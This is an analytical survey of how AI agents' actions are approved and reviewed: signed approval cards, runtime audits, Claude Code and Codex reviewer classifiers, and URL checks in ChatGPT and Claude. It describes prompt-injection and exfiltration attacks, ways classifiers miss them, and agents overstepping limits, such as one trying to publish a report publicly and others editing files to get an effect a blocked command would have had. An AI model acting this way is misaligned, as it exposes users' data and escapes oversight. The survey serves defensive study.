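This is trusted rendering at the third level of fidelity, exact arguments. The user can read the email's text because it is an argument. But if the call only names an attached file, as with the joinery firm's workbook, the card would show only the file's path, and the signature would cover only the path. To close both gaps, the gateway would have to add a digest of the file to the descriptor and list the workbook's sheets on the card.

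The card also includes almost no provenance information. It has a line about where the request came from, but the agent supplies that line, and the card marks it as unverified.

### What binding adds

Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials in which an agent under an attacker's control misbehaved in various ways. Four scenarios concern what happens after the user has approved:

- the software executes different arguments
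- it makes an approved payment twice
- it applies a standing permission to a new recipient
- it acts on a different file, because the approved path now leads somewhere else

When the approval covered a whole run or session instead of one action, all four succeeded in every trial. None succeeded against Agent Step-Up.

This result follows almost directly from the design, because the gateway has no signed approval for the changed action. It mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

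An approval bound to a call does not cover changes outside the call that alter its effect. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (2026) calls this stale consent. Suppose the joinery firm's user approves an email to a mailing list of clients, and a colleague then adds a competitor to the list. The call and its digest stay the same, but the competitor also receives the prices. The paper proposes EffectGuard, a program that does a trial run of risky actions so that the user can approve their effects.

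### What trusted rendering adds

Binding an approval to an exact action doesn't help a user who approves a harmful one. The researchers measured the card's value with AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent works on office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and encounters planted instructions meant to divert it. In 609 combinations of task and attack, the agent described the action the user expected but requested the attacker's action. A simulated approver compared the screen with the user's task.

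The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the screen showed the agent's description (95% confidence interval 42% to 65%) and 3% of the time with the card (0% to 11%). The attacks that succeeded with the card all used actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

The 3% is a best case because this simulated approver compares the whole card with the one the correct action would have produced, which no person could do. The researchers also simulated an approver who reads only the prominent fields and overlooks some differences. In a scripted test with a misdescribed harmful email, that approver let the email through every time when shown the agent's description and 10% of the time when shown the card.

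Another simulated approver believed the agent's words whenever they were on the screen. The card didn't help this approver, and the attack succeeded 54% of the time on either screen. Removing the agent's explanation from the card cut the success rate to 5%. A designer who doesn't know how users will read the card has a good reason to leave the explanation out, or at least to keep it collapsed, as Agent Step-Up does by default.

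Leaving out other details lets more attacks through. Even when the agent described its actions honestly, 20% of attacks got past the approver who reads the prominent fields if the card showed only the amount and the payee, compared with 6% for the full card. In emails, the harm was often in the text or in an extra recipient.

### Fifteen language models as approvers

Some products, such as Claude Code in auto mode, already let a model approve actions for the user, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 15 current language models from nine vendors. Each model received the user's request and one pending action, and had to approve or refuse it. Of the 34 actions, 23 were harmful. The other 11 were harmless but looked a little suspicious, such as a large payment that the user had requested. Each model judged every action four times per screen.

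| | Agent's description | Gateway's card |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
| Lowest and highest model | 13% and 52% | 90% and 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

The card cut the models' miss rate from 70% to 2%. The high miss rate with the description is weak evidence about the models' judgment, because many descriptions contained nothing to object to, and some harmful requests had the same description as a harmless one. When a request hid an extra recipient, the models never refused it from the description and always refused it from the card. When the description repeated a suspicious detail, such as a web address that resembled a familiar one, the models refused 96% of the requests without the card.

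The weakest result with the card was 88%, for actions where the wrong recipient or account was visible but looked plausible. Trusted rendering shows the approver the recipient or account, but the approver still has to recognize that it is wrong.

Most of the false alarms came from the way the researchers built the test. They had filled emails and uploads with placeholder text, which the card displayed. Of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, 88 cited the placeholder, for example because the user had asked for a report and the email contained only dummy text. Without those refusals, the false alarm rate would be about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the gain on harmful requests, because the models would have caught 92% of them even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

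The agent's explanation did not make these models' decisions worse. Removing it from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model, so the models evidently relied on the trusted fields.

The 98% comes from 23 handwritten examples and does not apply to human approvers. In the Cumulative Consent Ledger experiment, volunteers who saw the exact arguments still approved 43% of harmful requests. However, two-thirds of those requests were harmful only in light of earlier steps, while an approver could recognize the harmful ones in the Agent Step-Up test by comparing the card with the user's request.

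### Where the design did not help

No people took part in these tests, and the researchers assumed the rates at which the simulated approvers overlook things. The tests therefore can't show how often a real user would catch a harmful action.

Showing the approval card on a phone made no measurable difference. When the researchers showed it on the agent's own computer instead, without a signature, the results were the same in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver. The other three differed only because the phone version offered standing permissions. The two screens were bound to perform alike because no experiment tampered with the computer's display. A separate device mainly protects against an altered display, like the one in the Bybit theft. It also produces a signature that an outsider can check later.

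Standing permissions helped the approver who reads the prominent fields, reducing the success rate of emails to a new recipient from 20% to zero. They hurt the careless approver, raising that rate from 30% to 70%, because one tap also approved later uses.

Without limits on requests, at least one harmful request got through in every session. Agent Step-Up allows one open card per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but an agent that kept asking still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. If an approver misses one harmful request in five and sees three before the lockout, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, which is within that range.

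Approval also gives no protection where the policy doesn't require it. When the policy set a threshold for single payments but no limit on the total, the gateway let ten $50 payments through without a prompt. Adding a limit on the total stopped this. In another scenario, the policy let the agent save a false instruction to its own memory because the agent claimed the user had requested it.

Asking less often therefore risks skipping actions that matter. In a simulation where every prompt made the approver more careless, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything and in 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks under the second policy used actions that no longer triggered a prompt. Which policy does better in the simulation depends on how quickly approvers are assumed to tire, so these results can't establish which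 one is better in practice.

Agent Step-Up interfered little with ordinary work. The simulated approvers let the agent complete all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task.

### Three assumptions behind the proof

The researchers checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks and can prove that none exist in the model. It confirmed, among other things, that an action runs only if the user approved that action and that each approval permits at most one execution. The first of these results depends on three assumptions:

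1. The user decides from the card's trusted fields and not from the agent's explanation. Otherwise the user may read "send 5 to Alice" in the explanation and approve a payment of 500 to someone else.
2. Only the owner of the phone can register the first passkey for an account. Otherwise a valid approval may come from a key that the user never created.
3. The approval page is honest, meaning that it shows the card for the same action it asks the phone to sign. Otherwise the user may read one card and sign for another action.

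Using Tamarin, the researchers found an attack whenever they dropped one of the three assumptions. The third, the least obvious, is needed because a phone doesn't display the value it signs with a passkey, so the user has to trust the page. Agent Step-Up moves the page out of the agent's reach, but someone who took over the gateway could still deceive the user, as Bybit's attackers deceived its signers.

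In a dispute, anyone with the public key can verify which action the phone signed for, provided the second assumption holds. Proving that the user agreed to that action requires all three assumptions.

### How ten agent runtimes handle approval

A runtime is the software library that runs an agent's tool calls, and many developers rely on its built-in approval function. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, including the OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenClaw. One had no approval function and two had more than one kind, so the counts below are of approval functions, not runtimes. The researchers grouped failures by what the person sees, what the device signs and what the software then executes.

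| Where it can fail | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Trusted approval screen | Mostly left to the developer; only OpenClaw supplies a card that reveals invisible characters |
| Signed | Record that an outsider can verify | None |
| Executed | Binding to the exact arguments | 3 of 8 passed, 1 passed in part, 4 failed |
| Executed | One execution per approval | 2 of 7 passed; 5 could execute twice after a return to an earlier saved state |

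Agent Step-Up tested seven approval functions, and none limited the number of requests. In five runtimes, a single step by the agent produced 20 open approval requests. Nearly all the approval functions also run inside the agent's process, where an attacker who controls the agent can reach them.

The results for screens and signatures come from the researchers' reading of each library's code and documentation, and they reviewed OpenClaw without running it. They did not audit Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. A careful developer can close several of the gaps, for example by building the approval screen from the call's arguments. In four of the eight functions, however, adding an approval step doesn't by default guarantee that the approved action is the one that runs. One runtime still had this problem in the latest version tested, although an earlier report had listed only older versions as affected.

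Microsoft's design did better than the runtimes. It rejected changed arguments and accepted each approval only once. Its one weakness in signing is how it handles decimal numbers. Three of five sample numbers would produce a different digest in a program written in another language. As a result, a valid approval might be rejected, but a false one would not be accepted.

The display was a bigger problem in the Model Context Protocol, which lets a tool's server send the user a question. The researchers found that the protocol's software passes on the server's text unchanged. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical questions, and both went through once the user accepted. The protocol's specification already recommends a different method for sensitive requests.

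### AP2: a bound payment and an ambiguous display

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies binding to purchases an agent makes. Google developed it and contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that is writing standards for payments by agents.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs the contents of the shopping cart. The user then authorizes two records called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain a digest of the merchant's signed cart, so a mandate for one cart is invalid for any other. The user reviews the content on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen whose software is not allowed to use a language model.

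AP2 also lets an agent buy things while the user is away. The user approves limits in advance, such as acceptable products and merchants, and the agent later signs the purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment provider check the purchase against the limits. In that mode the user never sees the final cart, so the protection depends on how well the limits express what the user wants.

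The binding held in every test that Kodathala and colleagues ran. However, AP2's sample approval card is ambiguous because it shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, instead of the ID that AP2 uses to identify the payee. Two different payees can therefore look the same on the screen. They also found that a budget for several purchases works only if the developer's software keeps a running total. Both problems are in sample code or the developer's part of the work, not in the signed mandates.

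AP2's *Agent Authorization* gives the example of buying a rabbit for $150. The request puts the merchant's name and the price for the confirmation screen in one object, and the mandates in another. If the two objects disagree, the user could approve a purchase other than the one displayed, so trusted software has to check that they match.

This matters in a dispute because the stored mandates and receipts are good evidence of what the user's key signed, but the specification treats them as evidence of what the user saw. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a transaction reflects the user's intent.

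### The same idea in browsers and on the command line

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, gives the general goal a name, consent integrity, and defines it by four conditions:

1. Trusted software produces the description of the action from the action itself.
2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go, even if the action disguises it.
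3. The agent can neither alter the approval screen nor answer in the user's place.
4. The approval permits that action and no other.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a web browser. The researchers built the card into a working browser, where their software reads the pending action from the form behind a button instead of from the button's label. In one scenario, a button labeled "Save draft" would transfer 5,000 to a stranger. An ordinary confirmation would display "Save draft", while the card displays the transfer, the recipient and the amount, and marks the recipient and amount as coming from the page and not from the user's request. The card appears in the browser's own window, which the page can't change. When the browser sends the form, the software checks the recipient and amount against the approved ones.

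This design shows where a recipient or an amount came from, which Agent Step-Up's card does not. Unlike Agent Step-Up, it uses no second device and no signature, so it leaves no record that an outsider could verify.

The test set had 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without confirmation, 72% with an ordinary confirmation and none with the card. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without confirmation.

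The paper gives the range for models without confirmation as 68% to 100% in the abstract but 80% to 100% in the list of contributions. The results for individual models support the abstract's range, since Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest figure at 68%. The 100% comes from a model with seven trials in total, so the better guide is the 68% and 83% from the only two models with more than 100 trials.

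The zero comes from a test with a simulated user that followed a fixed rule. With the card, the simulated user refused every action that the software had marked as high risk. With the ordinary confirmation, it refused only if the description named an alarming action that it hadn't requested. The result therefore shows that the software recognized the attacks in this set, but not that a person would heed its warning.

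Weng's own prototype for coding agents analyzes commands, builds the approval screen and binds the approval to the command. It does not build the protected channel that the third condition requires, and it assumes that the agent can't act without going through the prototype.

The second condition is the hardest to meet on a command line. An email's recipient is easy to read, but a command can run a whole script or contain encoded text. Weng's software decodes a command where it can and shows the consequence, for example that the command will run code from the internet. If it can't determine what a command does, it labels the command uninspectable and prompts the user.

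Weng tested this on 1,330 commands from a public catalog of ways to misuse ordinary programs. The software identified a specific danger in 405 of them, labeled 792 uninspectable and let the other 133 (10.0%) run without a prompt. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it labeled 87.0% uninspectable and prompted for 95.9%. Because it prompted slightly more often for normal commands than for harmful ones, a user would learn almost nothing from seeing a prompt.

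The normal examples overstate the burden somewhat. They cover about 6,500 programs, far more than one developer uses, and the software labeled most of the commands uninspectable only because the program was not on its list of trusted ones. A longer list would reduce the number of prompts, but it would also let more harmful commands through, since all 133 that ran without a prompt used programs on the list. Weng concludes that software that checks only the command can't avoid this trade-off, and suggests also analyzing what a program does as it runs.

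## Claude Code's auto mode: a model as the reviewer

Weng's software evaluated commands without regard to the user's request, and it asked the user to confirm nearly all of them. Auto mode in Claude Code leaves the decision to a second language model, the classifier, which compares the agent's riskier actions with the user's request.

### From tool call to verdict

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes the order in which the software handles a tool call:

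1. Fixed rules come first. A "deny" rule stops the call, an "ask" rule sends the user a prompt, and an "allow" rule runs the call. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit any code.
2. Reading files and editing files in the working directory need no review, with a few exceptions such as protected settings files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and calls to outside tools.
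4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives a reason, usually just the name of the rule. It can then try a safer approach or ask the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is biased toward blocking. If it flags a call, the second processes the same material again and generates reasoning before its verdict. If the classifier gives no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the call.

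### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's messages or the results of tool calls, such as the text of a web page. The documentation describes these inputs for checks that Claude Code itself requests, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now run the check instead.

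Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the reviewer so the agent can't argue for its own action, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved it. In the Agent Step-Up tests, models shown only the agent's description approved most harmful requests.

Prompt injections arrive in tool results. If a file tells the agent to post the project's passwords to a web address, the classifier never receives the file, but it does receive the agent's call to send passwords to an outside address, which the user had not requested. A separate program scans tool results for suspicious instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads the results.

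Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on cases of overreach when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier gets little information about provenance or file contents. With the joinery firm's workbook, its input would include a request to send the price list and a call that attaches "prices-2026" to a message for the right client. It would probably allow the call, because nothing in its input mentions the cost sheet.

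### Rules for outbound content

The classifier trusts the working directory and the code repositories linked to it at the start of the session. It treats every other destination as external until the user or an administrator lists it as trusted.

Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. To send the data anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. However, the rule is written in prose that a model interprets, so it isn't guaranteed to block every case. Anthropic also warns that users who write their own list of absolute prohibitions lose the built-in exfiltration rule unless they include the defaults. For a guarantee, it recommends a deny rule, which takes effect before the call reaches the classifier.

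The user can clear most other blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, the user has to name both the file and the destination before content from a sensitive file can go into a code push. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defenses for agents, recorded auto mode's verdicts on calls that the user's message had not requested. It also tested the same instructions in the user's message, and auto mode then allowed every call. That fits the design, but auto mode therefore offers little protection to users who ask for something harmful without realizing it.

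A code push can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. According to Anthropic's August article, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs. It should block confidential material from going to a public repository, and secrets from going even to a private one. But the classifier assumes that a repository is private unless its address or something else it can read indicates otherwise, and it can't read the output of a command that looks up whether the repository is public. The documentation therefore suggests that users say so when it is.

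At launch, the classifier blocked pushes directly to a project's main branch. The current defaults allow them, but the classifier still checks their content. A team that wants a person to approve each push can add an "ask" rule.

Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do next. The classifier didn't need to analyze the report's contents, because the call showed a public destination that the user had not chosen.

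### Error rates at launch

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it published results for three sets of actions. The harmless actions were real tool calls by its employees. The 52 cases of overreach also came from real sessions, where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The exfiltration attempts were synthetic.

| | False alarms (10,000 real calls) | Misses (52 real cases of overreach) | Misses (1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts) |
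|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreach could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly determined that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

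Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when harmful actions are rare. If h is the share of actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of blocks that stop something harmful is:

correct blocks = h(1 − m) ÷ [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, then at the launch rates the classifier would block about 40 of the 9,999 harmless actions (0.4%) and have an 83% chance of blocking the harmful one. Only about one block in 50 would be correct.

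The first stage alone would produce about 850 false alarms for 0.93 expected catches. Adding the second stage removes about 810 of those false alarms and reduces the expected catches by 0.1. That is a reasonable trade for work on files the user can restore, but less so for emails. The remaining false alarms do little harm because the agent usually responds to a block by trying another approach. If every block prompted the user instead, about 49 of every 50 prompts would be unnecessary.

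By the same arithmetic, false alarms alone could explain the blocks that one customer saw. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a block if each consisted of 26 harmless actions.

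### An independent test with ambiguous tasks

Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (April 2026) tested a related weakness. They wrote 128 prompts for software operations work with a clear goal but unclear limits, such as which resources the agent could touch. They then judged each of the 253 actions that changed something.

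Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

By these figures, about 36 of every 100 harmful actions bypassed the classifier, which allowed another 45 and stopped 19. Reviewing file edits would therefore have helped, but most of the misses were actions the classifier reviewed and misjudged.

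The file edits mattered most when the agent was clearing out old files and records, where auto mode missed 92.9% of harmful actions. If the usual command was unavailable, the agent often got the same effect by editing the state file. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because users can review them through version control. But version control doesn't help when an edit affects something outside the project, or when the edited file is sent out before anyone reviews it.

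### Evidence from August 2026

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic gave the classifier more context, including whether a repository was public. The classifier's miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%.

Some of that gain could have come from tuning the classifier to attacks Anthropic had already seen, so Apollo also tested it on a set of attacks it never shared with Anthropic. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. If the old version's miss rate on this set was also 12%, the new version's would be about 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%), and most of the improvement would have carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

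Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

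This comparison is weaker than it looks because users chose their own mode. People who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The safety systems may also have flagged auto mode sessions for dangerous attempts that the classifier then blocked. Counting these harmless sessions in the total would lower the percentage.

These rates can't be compared directly. The 17% at launch was measured on overreach that Claude had attempted in Anthropic's own work, the 81% on tasks written to be ambiguous, and the 7% on planted attacks. The 6.3% and 2.4% are shares of flagged sessions, not of harmful actions, so they aren't miss rates. The classifier also changed between tests. Even so, the results suggest that it is much better at spotting an obvious attack than at noticing when a helpful agent has gone too far.

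### Codex's Auto-review

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Its optional Auto-review mode sends an action to a reviewing model only when the agent asks to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox's limits and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

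According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, which Claude Code withholds from its classifier. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning, but it can look things up without changing anything. This access makes it better able to trace where data came from, but it also means the agent's justifications and an attacker's text can reach it. A user can override a refusal for one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again.

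In OpenAI's own tests, published in April 2026, Auto-review refused 0.9% of requests that users had approved. It missed 9.7% of synthetic cases of overreach and 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run malicious code or send data out. The miss rate for injections was 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though the researchers considered many of those misses too minor to block. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's either, because each company wrote its own test.

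Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review can fail. Testers found ways to mislead it, and a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless or do the harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

### Both products against the same attacks

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on the same prompt injections. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using the versions available in July 2026. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or a fraudulent payment.

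| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence that auto mode works, because these Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. By contrast, Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Codex.

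The ten runs of each scenario were probably much alike, so zero successes in 720 runs is closer to zero in 72 independent runs. Even a true success rate of 4% could produce no successes in 72 independent runs. The attacks were also tuned against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, not any of the models tested. An attacker who tailored them to a newer model might do better. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

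Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. An outside researcher reported getting past auto mode's reviewer in August 2026.

### A reviewer from the same company

Auto mode's classifier is independent of the agent in some useful ways. It has different instructions, a narrower view of the session, and no task to finish. Trębacz and colleagues consider this separation important because an agent trying to complete a task may treat an approval as one more obstacle.

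But both models usually come from Anthropic. The default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5, and if that is unavailable, Claude Code generally uses the model running the session. Models with similar training may misread a request in the same way, so the reviewer may accept the agent's mistake. In that case, a second reviewer adds less protection than its error rate suggests, just as extra signers added little at Bybit when they all relied on the same screen.

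The launch results are consistent with this. The classifier missed 17% of Claude's real attempts at overreach, but only 5.7% of the synthetic exfiltration attempts. This is weak evidence, because overreach may be harder for any reviewer to recognize.

One way to reduce shared errors would be to use another company's model as the classifier. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) shows that this is technically possible. The researchers ran auto mode with its own rules but used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. Anthropic would still have written the rules, including the one that lets project edits skip review, so a different classifier wouldn't receive those edits either.

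### Beyond Claude Code

In late October 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The error rates it published in August apply only to Claude Code. Other apps may involve more messages and shared documents, and fewer files the user can restore, so their error rates may differ.

Auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. According to Anthropic (2026), it has also been the default in Claude Science, where available, since October 21. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* states that on Enterprise plans, most new tasks in Cowork, its agent for office work, still start with manual approval. The exception is Cowork's side panel in Chrome, where auto mode is the default.

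According to *Modes and Governance*, a third-party training course, a connector marked "Needs approval" prompts the user in manual mode, but in auto mode Claude decides. A user who chose that setting to see every outgoing email could therefore stop seeing them after switching to auto mode.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises users to supervise closely or return to manual approval when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. Vorwerck reports that some customers already check messages themselves. An engineering manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails, and an engineer at Nuro reviews each comment on a colleague's code before it goes out.

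Anthropic made a similar choice for Claude Duet, an assistant it released as a research preview on October 21. Inc. Russia reports that the classifier that protects Claude Code also checks Duet's actions, and that a second one stops card and identity document numbers from being passed on. Duet still shows the user the action and waits for approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything.

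## Web addresses that carry data: the checks in ChatGPT and Claude

Claude Duet requires the user to approve every message, but such a rule does not cover data that leaves inside a web address. An agent can disclose this data by opening a page, and a chat program or messaging service can disclose it by displaying what the agent wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic respond by restricting which addresses their models may fetch.

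### How a request discloses data

When an agent requests a page, the site's server receives the full address, and websites commonly log these addresses, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. Suppose the joinery firm's assistant is looking up timber prices, and a prompt injection leads it to request an address that ends with the firm's supplier costs. The server's owner receives those costs whether the server returns a normal page or an error.

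Images that load by themselves disclose data in the same way, and so do link previews, the boxes with a title and picture that messaging services add below a link. Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* describes previews as the default for links that users post. Slack's software visits the page to build the preview and, according to Slack, also fetches any image the page lists for that purpose.

Slack can therefore make the request as soon as the agent posts a message, perhaps hours before the user reads it. The request comes from Slack's servers, so a filter on the user's computer can't stop it. Slack stores responses for about 30 minutes to avoid repeating requests, but adding new data to an address makes it a new address, which Slack will still request.

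Without a preview, the user would have to click the link before any data left. The security company PromptArmor found in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* that people who used OpenClaw through the messaging app Telegram were exposed by default. OpenClaw has a setting that turns these previews off. Willison (2024) pointed out in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that apps that post to Slack can also opt out of previews for their messages.

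### A message that needed no approval

In May 2026 PromptArmor tested Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, and showed how this kind of leak can get around an approval check on sending messages. Microsoft's documentation said the agent asks permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. But the agent did not ask when the user was the only recipient, and users could not change this.

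The exemption can expose the user's files, even though nobody else receives the message. In the test, the message contained images from an outside website, and their addresses included download links for the user's files. When the user opened the message, the program requested the images, and the website received links that let anyone download those files. This happened in all five trials, according to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The activity list showed the user a completed task and a Teams action, but not the message's content, even after the user clicked on the action. Five trials by a company that sells protection against such attacks can't show how common the problem is.

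An approval prompt would have helped only if it displayed the image addresses. A prompt that showed the message as the recipient would see it might itself have caused the leak, because displaying the images means requesting them. An approval prompt therefore has to show such addresses as text, without loading anything from them.

### Why a list of trusted sites is weak

OpenAI gives two reasons why letting an agent visit only well-known sites is not enough as an egress check. The first is that many legitimate sites use redirects, which forward a visitor to another address. A request that starts at a trusted site can therefore end up at an untrusted one with the data still attached. Tenable (2025) found this weakness in an earlier ChatGPT check, which always allowed one domain whose links forwarded visitors to other websites.

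The second is that a short list excludes most of the web, so users get frequent warnings about harmless pages and learn to click through them.

Such lists work better for an agent that needs only a few sites, and network firewalls around coding agents often use them. A list short enough to be safe would block much of a general assistant's work.

### OpenAI's check for public addresses

OpenAI's newer check, which it described in January 2026, tests the whole address instead of the site's reputation:

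1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When the agent is about to fetch an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent can load the page or image.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before opening the link.

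If the crawler recorded an address without access to the conversation, the address is unlikely to contain the conversation's secrets. In the joinery example, the crawler may well have recorded the timber page's address, but not that address with the firm's costs added.

Exact matching also makes redirects much less dangerous. A server can forward only the information it receives, and a request for an already public address gives it no private text.

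The check will also stop some harmless requests, since a crawler can't have recorded every page published this morning or any page that requires a login. Users can get around this by pasting the address themselves. As far as the security researcher Johann Rehberger can tell, ChatGPT treats an address in the user's own message as safe for that chat (*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on his blog Embrace The Red).

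Rehberger had reported leaks through automatically loaded images to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added a first check that December, but he later found ways around it and places where it was missing, including the macOS and iOS apps. He warns that the new check could also be missing in places, because it protects only features whose developers use it. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), by March 2026 the new check also covered page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and both searches and page visits in Deep Research, its tool for longer investigations.

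### Claude's rule and the July 2026 gap

Anthropic's rule depends on where an address came from. In September 2025, Anthropic launched a web fetch tool for developers. Claude could use it to fetch only addresses that the user had provided or that an earlier search or fetch had returned, not addresses it composed itself (Willison, 2025). Software enforced the rule, so it held even if a prompt injection led Claude to try to break it.

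The weak point was the links in fetched pages, because a page's owner chooses them and can generate new ones for a particular visitor. In July 2026 Ayush Paul disclosed that a website could lead the Claude chatbot through a series of the site's links and learn private information from the ones it chose. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) reports that Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Claude had composed none of the addresses, and the rule permitted each one.

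Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally. It fixed the problem by stopping Claude from following links it finds in fetched pages. This makes Claude less convenient for research, because it can open a linked page only if a search returns the address or the user provides it.

OpenAI's check should stop links that a site generates during the conversation, since the crawler would not have recorded them, but it would not stop links the site's owner published long before.

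Anthropic's fetch tool for developers is still more permissive by default than the chatbot. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the tool accepts links from earlier fetch results and addresses in the results of the developer's own tools, even if a tool is only repeating text that Claude wrote. This weakens the ban on Claude composing addresses. Developers can exclude any of these sources.

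| Product | Addresses the model may fetch automatically | What happens with other addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Those in the crawler's records or the user's messages | Another site or a warning |
| Claude chatbot | Those in the user's messages or search results | Blocked |
| Claude's fetch tool for developers, default settings | Those in the user's messages, search results, fetched pages or results of the developer's tools | Blocked |

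The developers' tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters and addresses that seem to contain a password or access key unless the user or developer supplied that password or key in their instructions.

### What a choice of address can reveal

Both companies' rules limit what an agent can write in an address, but the agent still chooses which permitted address to request. A site's owner who sees that choice can learn something from it. The most that a series of choices can reveal is:

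information ≤ k × log₂ N bits

Here N is the number of permitted addresses and k is the number of requests. One bit can hold the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the user is a customer of a certain bank.

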